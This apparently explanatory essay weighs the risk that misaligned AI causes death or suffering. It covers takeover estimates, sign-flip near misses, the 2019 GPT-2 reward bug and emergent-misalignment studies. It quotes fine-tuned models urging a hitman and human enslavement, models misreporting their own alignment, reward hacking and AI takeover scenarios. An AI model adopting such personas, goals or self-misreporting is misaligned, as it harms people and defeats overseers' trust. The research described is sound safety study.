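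Recent estimates are mostly about death. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He attributes most of this to industrial expansion and the takeover itself. For AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something that amounts to killing them, he suggests an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. These are not estimates of torture, though he counts as deaths some outcomes that victims would consider worse than death, such as having their minds altered without their consent. He says the result would probably be worse than death if the motive were to carry out a threat, but gives no separate estimate for that case. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

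A survey from February 2026 asked people at a conference on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer among the 59 who agreed to share theirs was 25%. The question did not separate extinction from disempowerment, or disempowerment with severe suffering from disempowerment without it, and some respondents remarked that a disempowered humanity might be perfectly well off. Popular estimates of "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of catastrophe, have the same problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a p(doom) do not all mean the same catastrophe, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing everyone.

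This also limits the use of Christiano's ratio, which has to be multiplied by another probability to give an estimate. In a forecasting tournament of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out seven people who answered zero. One hundredth of those figures is about one in 100 million to about one in 270.

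## Is an AI that cares slightly or almost correctly about humans safer than an indifferent one?

An indifferent superintelligence would have no reason of its own to keep people alive or to hurt them. An AI whose makers partly succeeded in making it care about people might want the right things for them but care very little, or it might care a great deal but be slightly wrong about what is good for them. Christiano thinks even slight concern would probably stop an AI from killing everyone for their resources, while Soares and Yudkowsky think it would probably make no difference. A few other writers think an AI with nearly human values could be far more dangerous than one whose goal has nothing to do with people.

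### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of this gain comes from saving time. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to build its industry more slowly, and he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years, so his range seems reasonable for an AI that plans to use the resources of other galaxies over roughly that period. He considers the energy stored in plants and animals negligible by comparison. Another participant in the discussion argued that guarding people would also take few resources, because several superintelligent guards per human would use little energy compared with keeping that human alive.

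On these figures, an AI would spare people if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of everything else it could have. That would take very little concern for people. A trillionth of the human economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that humanity would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist. A tiny share of a superintelligence's resources would also be plenty for people to live on, since a trillionth of the sun's output is roughly 20 times the power humanity uses now.

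Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thinks indifference is one of the less likely causes. AIs at war with each other might not be able to delay even a few days to keep people alive. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to stop them from interfering, and some AIs might dislike humans.

Christiano also had to explain why an AI would care about people at all, and his evidence was that humans care somewhat about other creatures. He estimated that people collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want, and he found it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as having to trade favours without being clever enough to keep exact accounts of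 them. Christiano thought the list supported his side. If kindness has ten separate causes that add together, other minds will probably have some causes of their own, and an AI that learns by imitating people and has to seem kind to them already has two. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that evolution shaped people while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness ever became a disadvantage in training, it might disappear.

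### Caring in the wrong way

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish an AI that has all of our values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. An AI with all of them would set aside a small region where people could live well, as Christiano hopes. An AI with only some might produce something awful however many resources it devoted to us. Their example is an AI that cares about everything people care about except novelty, and so makes everyone live the same "best" day over and over.

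Soares and Yudkowsky then suppose that an AI picks up millions of small preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on that one. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge as faithfully as their desire for love, and fill their small world with pain. Or it might copy everyone into a computer and leave them alone, so that whoever first learned to control the system could rule the others until the stars burned out. Soares and Yudkowsky present these as examples, not predictions, and expect that an AI would never get as far as any of them.

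Soares had told Christiano that even human kindness rarely means giving weaker creatures what they want. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them too, and Soares would not count that as survival. He thought most ways of caring slightly about people would leave them dead or much altered, but he wasn't sure his confidence was above 90%.

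Like other counting arguments, this reply shows that there are many wrong ways to care about people, but not how often training would produce one of them. Christiano has only one example of a kind species, but it is at least an observation. The reply does show that the billionth in his argument secures only survival. Survival is better than extinction for most purposes, but people have to be alive to be tortured. In two of the examples above, the world of revenge and the computer with a dictator, living people are in the power of someone who might want to hurt them.

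Christiano's argument also applies to cruelty. If keeping people alive takes so few resources that an AI could do it out of slight kindness, it could also do it out of slight cruelty. He says that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would matter more than the resources at stake, and he set spite aside when he discussed kindness. Soares and Yudkowsky write in a footnote that an AI would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, since human writing is full of both, unless something biased it towards the things people speak fondly of.

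Training would probably bias an AI's preferences about humans toward kindness, because people overwhelmingly write about torture as a bad thing, and developers reward models for being helpful and punish them for being cruel. But an AI with many small preferences could act on both kind and cruel ones. It could spend one billionth of its resources on a pleasant habitat for humans and another billionth on something horrible. So for a person who cares mainly about avoiding torture, an AI with slight concern for humans is better than an indifferent one only if the process that shapes its preferences is much better at producing kindness than cruelty.

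### Near misses

*The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a forum post from 2012, is an early statement of the view that nearly human values are worse than none. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for an AI with the right values. The post describes an AI that truly loves humanity but decides to put it down like an old, sick dog, using a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. Another AI in the post cuts each person's brain in half because the two halves have slightly different desires. Its author, a software developer, compares the designs around a friendly AI to a minefield and doubts that programmers could cross it, since nobody can write even an autopilot that is safe on the first try.

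A commenter argued that trying to build a friendly AI doesn't obviously help, because designs close to a friendly one can be much worse than random ones that just kill people. Human error, the commenter added, makes it all but certain that we will build something bad even with a good design in hand. Another commenter objected that people are nowhere near competent enough to get that close to a friendly AI, and are far more likely to build one that just kills everyone. The post's own examples also don't fully support its conclusion, since most of its monsters kill people or force happiness on them, which is bad but isn't torture.

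Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on his website Reducing Suffering, gives examples that do involve suffering. In one, which he calls *SignFlip*, an AI contains a perfect description of everything humans value, and its makers tell it to bring about as much of that as possible. An error then puts a minus sign in front of the description, so the AI tries to make the world as bad as possible by human standards.

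In his other case, *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as it can, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of minds with depression, schizophrenia or other serious disorders. Tomasik considers this more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple. It would contain far less suffering for its size than SignFlip, because nothing in the AI's plan aims at suffering. An anaesthetic that worked on these minds would not interfere with the AI's goal, whereas it would defeat the AI's goal in SignFlip, so only SignFlip gives an AI a reason to torture anyone.

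Tomasik also gives a small real example of an almost correct answer doing more harm than a useless one. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff about an email that told Podesta to change his password. Charles Delavan meant to reply that the email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers who had sent it got into the account. A correct reply would have stopped them, and a page of gibberish would have done no harm.

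### A toy calculation

Near misses are a particular problem for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. If you want more of something rare, such as paperclips, a sign error that makes an AI minimize it does little harm, because there was little of it to lose. But suffering is also rare compared with how much a determined superintelligence could create, so an AI meant to minimize suffering can improve only a little on the default future, while a sign error could make that future far worse.

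Tomasik illustrates this with invented numbers. Let *M* be the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could create in the part of the universe we can reach, and suppose that the future will contain 10^-6 × *M* by default. Now suppose people build a concern for suffering into an AI. At best it prevents all suffering. But there is a probability *p* that its sign flips, in which case it creates *M*. The expected amount of suffering is then

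*p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pM*.

This is more than the default if *p*, the chance of a SignFlip, is greater than one in a million, in which case building in the concern does more harm than good. Kokotajlo estimates the chance of a programming error that reverses an AI's values at one in 30,000, which would make expected suffering about 33 times the default.

The threshold depends only on the two amounts of suffering. If the default future contained a thousandth of *M*, the threshold would be one in a thousand. A flipped AI might also cause much less suffering than *M*, because its description of suffering was crude or because people limited what it could do. If it caused only a ten-thousandth of *M* and the default stayed at 10^-6 × *M*, the threshold would rise to one in a hundred. The calculation counts only suffering, so someone who also values happiness can't use it alone to decide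 whether to build the AI.

Tomasik is undecided about whether the consideration is decisive. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such problems, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI. He also notes that an AI told only to create happiness would have no reason to create suffering if the sign of its goal were flipped. It would try to minimize happiness, and an empty universe would contain none.

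He draws a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research, meaning work on giving AIs the values we intend. With no such research, nobody is trying to give AIs human values, so the risk of narrowly missing them is close to zero. The risk rises to a peak as research increases, then falls to zero when alignment is perfect. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% or 100%. More alignment research increases near-miss risk before the peak and reduces it after. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on, and the curve's shape doesn't show whether the peak is high enough to matter.

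The curve also leaves out other ways an AI could cause suffering, which Tomasik thinks might outweigh near misses. A paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating creatures in agony if the results were useful, while the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst kinds of pain. A near-miss AI could also misunderstand what a mind is and create far fewer creatures that can feel anything. Still, he thinks SignFlip and its more realistic variants might be bad enough, even at a very low probability, to make near misses especially dangerous overall, though he says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

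### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

To address this problem, Yudkowsky proposed in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a *hyperexistential* outcome. He defines this as an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

Suppose we wrote down our true values as a formula *V* and built an AI to maximize it. An AI that maximizes −*V* would have almost the same design. The simplicity calculation made cruelty improbable because a cruel goal needs extra bits to specify humans and suffering. An AI that contains *V* already has those bits, so the cruel goal is about one bit away, and the counting argument that torture is improbable gives little reassurance. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could also learn from *V* exactly what to threaten it with.

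One tempting fix is to replace the goal *V* with *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* is a decoy that assigns an enormous penalty to something worthless that nobody would make. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number on it. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, the AI will try to make *U* as low as possible. Suppose a tonne of matter used for torment would lower *V* by 1,000, and the same tonne made into these pieces of paper would lower *W* by a million. The AI would then use the matter for paper rather than torment. It would still kill everyone, but this would be no worse than an AI that wanted paperclips.

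The decoy fails if the AI can redesign itself. A working AI with the goal *U* wants to prevent those pieces of paper from existing. It can see that nobody would have a reason to make them if its goal didn't mention them. Because the goal does, an error might reverse it, or an extortionist might use the paper as a threat. The best way to prevent the paper is therefore to build a successor whose goal doesn't include *W*. This is similar to our reasoning when we added *W* to protect *V*.

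Yudkowsky considers changing *W* to penalise an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once by itself over the history of the universe. The AI would then have a lasting reason to keep *W*. But the penalty has to be large enough to distract a reversed AI and small enough that a working one doesn't neglect *V* to prevent a harmless event. This could work if the event were very easy to prevent and a reversed AI could cause it in large numbers. Even then, *W* wouldn't protect against an error that flipped only *V* before the program added *W*.

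A forum commenter suggested a simpler safeguard against a flipped sign. Let *U* run from 0 for the worst world to 1 for the best, and let *X* be something trivial that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The AI's goal is to maximize *XU*, so it sets *X* to 1 and makes the best world, which scores 1. If the sign flips and the AI minimizes *XU* instead, it sets *X* to −1 and still makes the best world, which now scores −1. This protects only against a flip in the sign of the whole goal. If someone defined *U* backwards, so that the worst world scored 1 and the best scored 0, the AI would make the worst world whether it maximized or minimized *XU*.

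Yudkowsky would prefer to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. He has in mind an early AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids large effects on the world that its operators have not approved. Its goal would not include a full account of human values, and above all would not rank the things people consider worse than death. If people train it on examples, they should give death and every worse fate the same label, "bad". If the sign of its goal were then reversed, the AI would pursue "bad" in general, and nothing in its goal would favour torture over a quick death.

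Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can get this kind of distance from ordinary disasters. An AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34, and the only remedy is to prevent the errors. But an outcome worse than death requires an AI to aim at a small, specific target, and he thinks it's worth staying well away from that target even if hitting it would take considerable bad luck.

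Two readers of the article raised good objections. One argued that an AI that gives death and worse fates the same label won't care which one happens if circumstances force it to choose, and won't help a severely ill person who is begging to die. The other could not see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since values are comparisons. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, you have to compare that with being in pain.

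The second objection is right that any superintelligence would learn that people fear torture more than death, and this idea is common in the ordinary human writing used to train models. However, the proposal is about whether the AI's goals distinguish torture from death, and somebody can know the rules of chess in detail without caring who wins. It is less clear whether training can keep this knowledge from shaping the AI's goals, because a model that already knows the difference might apply it even if every label it sees is the same. Yudkowsky allows that simple errors might still lead an AI to human values in a form it could act on.

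### The GPT-2 sign error

OpenAI researchers made a real sign error in 2019, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". One of their aims was to make GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, continue stories cheerfully. People picked the most positive and happy of four possible continuations. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score, *r*. The team then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that scored highly.

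A model that chases the score alone soon produces nonsense. In one of the team's tests, which used an automatic measure of cheerfulness, the model wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary text, so that GPT-2 was really trying to maximise

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training would write a given continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model would write it, and β scales the penalty. The penalty is larger for continuations that the new training has made more likely.

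Somebody reorganising the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing all of *R* would give −*r* + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model both for gloomy text and for drifting away from ordinary language, and would normally produce obvious gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term, leaving −*r* − β log(π/ρ). This trained the model to write the continuations people would rate lowest while still keeping to natural English.

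The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so they didn't notice until training had finished. They suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With one, any rater who noticed the problem could have halted the training.

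In a later video script, *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer blames a single minus sign and calls the result an evil AI. The story shows that sign errors get past competent people. It is also fairly good evidence for Yudkowsky's rule. Ziegler and colleagues called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only on the scale they had given the model. Nobody had asked the raters to distinguish obscenity from anything worse, so the reversed training didn't push the model toward anything worse. If the instructions had ranked fifty kinds of cruelty, the reversed training would have pushed the model toward the worst of them.

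The same team also made a more ordinary mistake. They asked people to choose accurate summaries of news articles, and the raters preferred sentences copied straight from the article, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The best-trained models learned to copy whole sentences almost all the time. This was also a near miss, but a harmless one. One project can't show how often near misses turn out badly, but most ways to get a goal slightly wrong are presumably more like copying sentences than reversing a sign.

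### Does a flipped sign matter for today's AIs?

Kokotajlo's estimate comes from a forum discussion of the GPT-2 bug, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. He said he had no specific figure in mind before the discussion. He reached 1 in 30,000 by guessing how likely he had previously felt the catastrophe was, then dividing by ten in response to an opponent's argument. He agreed that developers would probably catch the error in time, but he could imagine them missing it through gross negligence or because the AI learned much faster than anyone expected.

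His opponent estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch with a reversed reward would kill everybody before anyone noticed the error. He had often made sign errors himself, and the system usually failed to learn anything. A system with a reversed reward misbehaves from the start, while it is still too stupid to hide it, so people turn it off. He thought the danger would be real if developers first built a very capable AI and then gave it a goal to follow literally, but he doubted that they would do this.

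The reassurance has weakened on this point, because developers now train a language model on an enormous amount of text before they reward it for anything. The model already has broad knowledge and many skills by the time a reversed reward could affect it. GPT-2 had also learned to write before the bug, which is why it quickly produced fluent obscenity. A future model might understand its situation well enough to conceal a reversed goal. But it would have to acquire that goal first, and a reversed reward teaches it by reinforcing visibly bad answers.

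The same mistake could easily happen with current methods. Many developers train models directly on pairs of answers, one marked better and the other worse, and swapping the marks would have much the same effect as flipping the sign. But anyone testing the model would be likely to notice. Companies also use rewards that have little to do with human values, such as whether a program passes its tests. If one of those were reversed, the model would learn to write programs that don't work.

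After training, an AI usually has no single sign that could flip and reverse its goal. SignFlip imagines an AI that consults a formula for human values whenever it makes a decision, so a cosmic ray could change its goal by altering one symbol. A language model in use has no such formula. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and changing one at random will usually do nothing noticeable or make the model slightly worse. A participant in the same discussion added that even in a system with an explicit reward function, a flipped sign would determine the AI's behaviour only if the developers had no checksums, routine tests for corrupted data.

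SignFlip also requires almost everything else to go right. One of the sceptics in the discussion pointed out that the AI must have a correct description of what people value, be very good at acting on it, and have a single fault in exactly the wrong place. If the description is poor, a reversed AI will aim at something other than human misery and may just use people as raw material. Nobody can yet write down *V*, so a literal SignFlip is very unlikely with methods like today's. It would become more likely if alignment research produced an explicit and accurate description of human values and someone then built an AI to maximise it.

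## What do the language models built so far show about the goals that training produces?

Most of today's powerful AIs are language models. Each starts out as a network that predicts the next word of human writing. At that stage it has no fixed character and can continue a sermon as easily as a horror story. Developers then train it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI did this for the forerunner of ChatGPT, using rankings of its answers to reward those that fit the character. In 2022 it was largely unclear how a helpful, honest and harmless AI should sound, and companies have been filling in the details since.

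The characters a language model can write as are therefore mostly ones that people have described, so they are far from a random sample of possible minds. They include torturers and cruel machines. Futurism's coverage of the experiments described below quotes a summary of a war in which an AI wiped out most people but kept five alive to torture out of hatred, which is the plot of Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". A network trained on human writing probably already has the idea of such a machine, so a description as short as "behave like an evil AI" is enough to specify the behavior.

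A character that can be described briefly is easy for training to produce, but a model won't have that character unless training produces it. Since early 2025, researchers have found that training sometimes does this by accident.

### The insecure code experiments

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole but no comments or warnings. The team had also removed every mention of security from the requests.

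On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, and what someone should do if they were bored or fed up with their husband. Fine-tuned models suggested taking expired medicine for boredom and hiring a hitman to kill the husband. They also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 100 for harm and separately for coherence, so that incoherent answers would not be counted as harmful. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

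The team called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after training on a narrow bad task. They ran three comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did "jailbroken" models, which the team had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

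The third comparison is the most informative. The team kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind an answer matters, since an assistant looks malicious when it secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program but not when it helps a teacher. A referee for *Nature* thought this explanation made the models sound too human, and that a reassuring phrase in the request might simply have outweighed everything else.

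The effect also appeared with training data that looks almost meaningless. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued lists of numbers, deleted the instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the 14,927 resulting sequences. Numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often. The new copy gave misaligned answers, mainly when a question had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction had almost no effect.

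The researchers also found the effect in a *base model*, which had learned only to predict text. This suggests that the problem doesn't depend on assistant training, which might have caused it by teaching models in detail what bad behaviour is. The base model test is less clean than the others, because the model responded to everything with code and the researchers had to put their questions inside a half-written program.

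The 20% covers all misaligned answers, not only cruel ones. Dangerous advice counts as misaligned, as does a wish to enslave humanity, and none of the eight questions asks about torture. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee pointed out that on 48 further questions, which the team had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less. The team replied with results for GPT-4.1, which were much higher than GPT-4o's.

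### Does it happen in other models?

Other groups soon produced emergent misalignment with other data. Turner and colleagues trained models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. According to the *Peer Review File*, up to 40% of these models' answers were misaligned, with coherence above 95%, so the training had not simply broken the models. Chua and colleagues used advice that was only subtly harmful. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on medical advice, 40% after legal advice and 51% after security advice. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so 18%, 5% and 14% of the time.

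Researchers at OpenAI found that misalignment can appear even when the training data mixes good examples with bad ones. It appeared when at least about 25% of the medical advice was bad, but for code, about 75% had to be insecure.

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who trained eight openly available models on each of thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with roughly 400 test items for each, and left out items on the subject of the training. One of the eight is anti-human sentiment, which is the closest to the question of torture. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before the training and *r*′ the rate after it, the score is

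Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

This score is the amount by which the training raised the rate of bad behaviour, divided by the largest increase possible. A model whose rate rose from 10% to 55% would score 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

Averaged over the datasets, the anti-human score was 0.46 for the worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four others scored about 0.24. The two most recently released models hardly changed, with 0.07 for Gemma-4-31B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Two models are weak evidence that newer models are resistant, and the zero may be a result of the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained each model through a small set of added weights, which in Qwen3.8-27B were applied to only some of the components that pass information between words. Ministral's score is also doubtful because the training made the model less capable, which can worsen the score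 without any change of character.

Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the original eight questions. On average, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, although other tests showed that they had changed, most visibly by becoming more discriminatory. So the result of the most famous version of the experiment depends a good deal on the model. Betley's team found stronger effects in more capable models, and Turner's team mostly did too, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size.

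### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, to give bad advice about medicine, or a general one, to give bad answers about everything. Both rules fit the examples, so fit alone doesn't obviously explain why models so often learn the general one. Experts surveyed before this result became known failed to predict it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They could get a model to learn the narrow rule only by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, much like the one that kept GPT-2 writing natural English. Without the penalty, the model learned the general rule. The general rule fitted the training examples better and was less disrupted by small random changes to the network. It also had more influence on the model's predictions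 of ordinary text, which suggests that it uses something the network had already learned from human writing.

These experiments bear on the argument about simplicity. In English, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" are both short, and the second is shorter. The general rule also seems to be simpler inside these networks, by measures that don't depend on the choice of description language. This fits the earlier point that a goal needs few extra bits once a network has the concepts for it, which is as true of kind goals as of cruel ones.

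In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report two results consistent with this. They varied the pace of training to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also use the network's internal activity before the bad training began to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become, so the training apparently brought out something already present in the network.

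### "Evil" directions inside models

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can average the activations that go with harmless answers and those that go with harmful ones, and the difference gives a direction from harmless to harmful in the space of possible activations. Adding a little of this direction while the model is running tends to make its answers more harmful, and subtracting it tends to make them less harmful. Chen and colleagues, in work that Betley and colleagues summarise, call such directions *persona vectors* and used them to raise and lower emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad data ended up with the same direction for general misalignment.

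This is the nearest thing in a language model to the minus sign in SignFlip. It leads toward whatever human writing associates with bad answers, which is a strange mixture rather than the exact reverse of human values.

A team at OpenAI examined the mixture with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. The feature that most strongly affected emergent misalignment was a "toxic persona", which responds to abusive speech and dysfunctional relationships. The next four responded to sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, and joking lists of what not to do. Somebody who writes a satirical guide to ruining your health doesn't want anyone to follow it. If these models give terrible advice largely because they are imitating such writers, then a terrible answer is weak evidence that the model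 has any preference for harm.

There may not be a single evil character to switch on, either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models prompted to take on an evil persona show a different pattern of behaviour.

### What the models report about themselves

Researchers can also ask a fine-tuned model to describe itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on the 6,000 insecure programs. They then retrained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to see whether this would undo the damage.

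At each stage they took three measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure harmfulness, they gave the models provocative prompts and had GPT-4.1 grade the worst of ten answers. To measure intentions, they asked the models to choose between options such as avoiding harm and accepting it to achieve their goals. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. The untouched models scored close to zero throughout. The others had these averages:

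| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Models that behaved worse generally rated themselves worse, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself gives useful warning. But in the trivia models, the second round of training reduced the harmful intentions they reported by 90% and their harmful answers by only about 40%. Most of the remaining harmful answers came from the two smaller model sizes. The models' self-reports therefore greatly overstated how much their behavior had improved. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as bad in the same way that it learns to give bad answers, without examining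 itself.

Some models describe themselves in ways that don't match their behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified themselves as aligned AIs.

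Studies can also overestimate how easily good data repairs the damage. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. They take this to show that the whole phenomenon is brittle and depends on surface features of the data. Some other repairs only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite models that passed the standard tests after being repaired but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue.

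### A goal, or a role?

An anonymous referee for *Nature* observed that most writing on misalignment is about AIs that would harm people as a means to something else, such as their own survival. Some of the insecure-code model's answers sound like that, but the referee said that others express hatred of humanity as a final value, for instance by "declaring pleasure in human suffering". The referee considered this an especially important kind of misalignment and wanted the paper to discuss it.

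Betley and colleagues were more cautious. They agreed that there was plenty of evidence of bad behaviour for its own sake, but felt unable to draw a strong conclusion and thought it very hard to say anything meaningful about these models' goals. The published paper describes the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A second referee doubted that the models were even learning misaligned personas, because only a minority of answers were bad and the tests used a setting that makes answers vary more. The team repeated the tests at lower settings and still found the effect, with no clear pattern.

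The alternative explanation is that the model has adopted a role rather than acquired a goal. A model that has learned to predict human writing can infer what sort of author would supply sabotaged code without disclosing it, and then write as that author would on other subjects. According to Qureshi, Owain Evans, who supervised the research, thinks this is the most likely explanation. OpenAI found more direct evidence in a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working before it answers. The original model sometimes referred in its working to its role as ChatGPT. After OpenAI rewarded it for wrong answers in a narrow field, it occasionally described its role as a "bad boy persona" instead.

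An AI with the goal of causing suffering would do whatever it expected to cause the most, whereas a model playing a role does whatever its character would probably say or do next. If the character is a sadist, the two will usually look alike in a short conversation, but they should behave differently under some conditions.

One such condition is a change in incentives, because an AI with a goal should behave differently when the same act starts to work against that goal. In Betley and colleagues' tests of deception, the model behaved much the same whether it was told it could gain points or lose them. This suggests that the model was not pursuing points, though it may have had some other goal.

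The insecure-code models behaved considerably worse when users asked for answers in the form of computer code, and some misbehaved only then. Other models that the team trained misbehaved only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. An AI that wanted people to suffer would want it whether or not these cues were present. The results therefore fit a role that comes and goes with cues better than a lasting goal, although an AI that was hiding a goal might also show it selectively.

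A sharper test would make a model choose between sounding cruel and causing harm. Suppose a model controls a simulated hospital and can either send the patients a vicious message they will never read or make a dull change to a spreadsheet that doubles their pain. A model playing a fictional villain might well send the message, while a model that wanted suffering would edit the spreadsheet, even if that took many careful steps and nothing in the task reminded it of villains. The experiments on emergent misalignment described here mostly grade models' written answers to questions, so they can't show which option a model would choose.

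The available evidence favours the view that the models are playing a role rather than pursuing a final goal. This is somewhat reassuring, because prolonged torture would require an AI to persist for years while doing other things, and a role that depends on cues may lapse. An AI with a final goal would also have a reason to protect that goal from further training. But a role can still cause harm if the system can act. A model that writes the command to release a poison because its character would do so has still released the poison. And if training reinforced the role in every setting until no cue could dislodge it, it would differ little from a goal.

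Similar persistence has appeared in more realistic training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which emergent misalignment arose under realistic conditions. Standard safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. The misalignment went away when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between being bad and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating, such as rigging the tests that a program has to pass. How people write about an act therefore seems to affect what a model learns from being rewarded for it.

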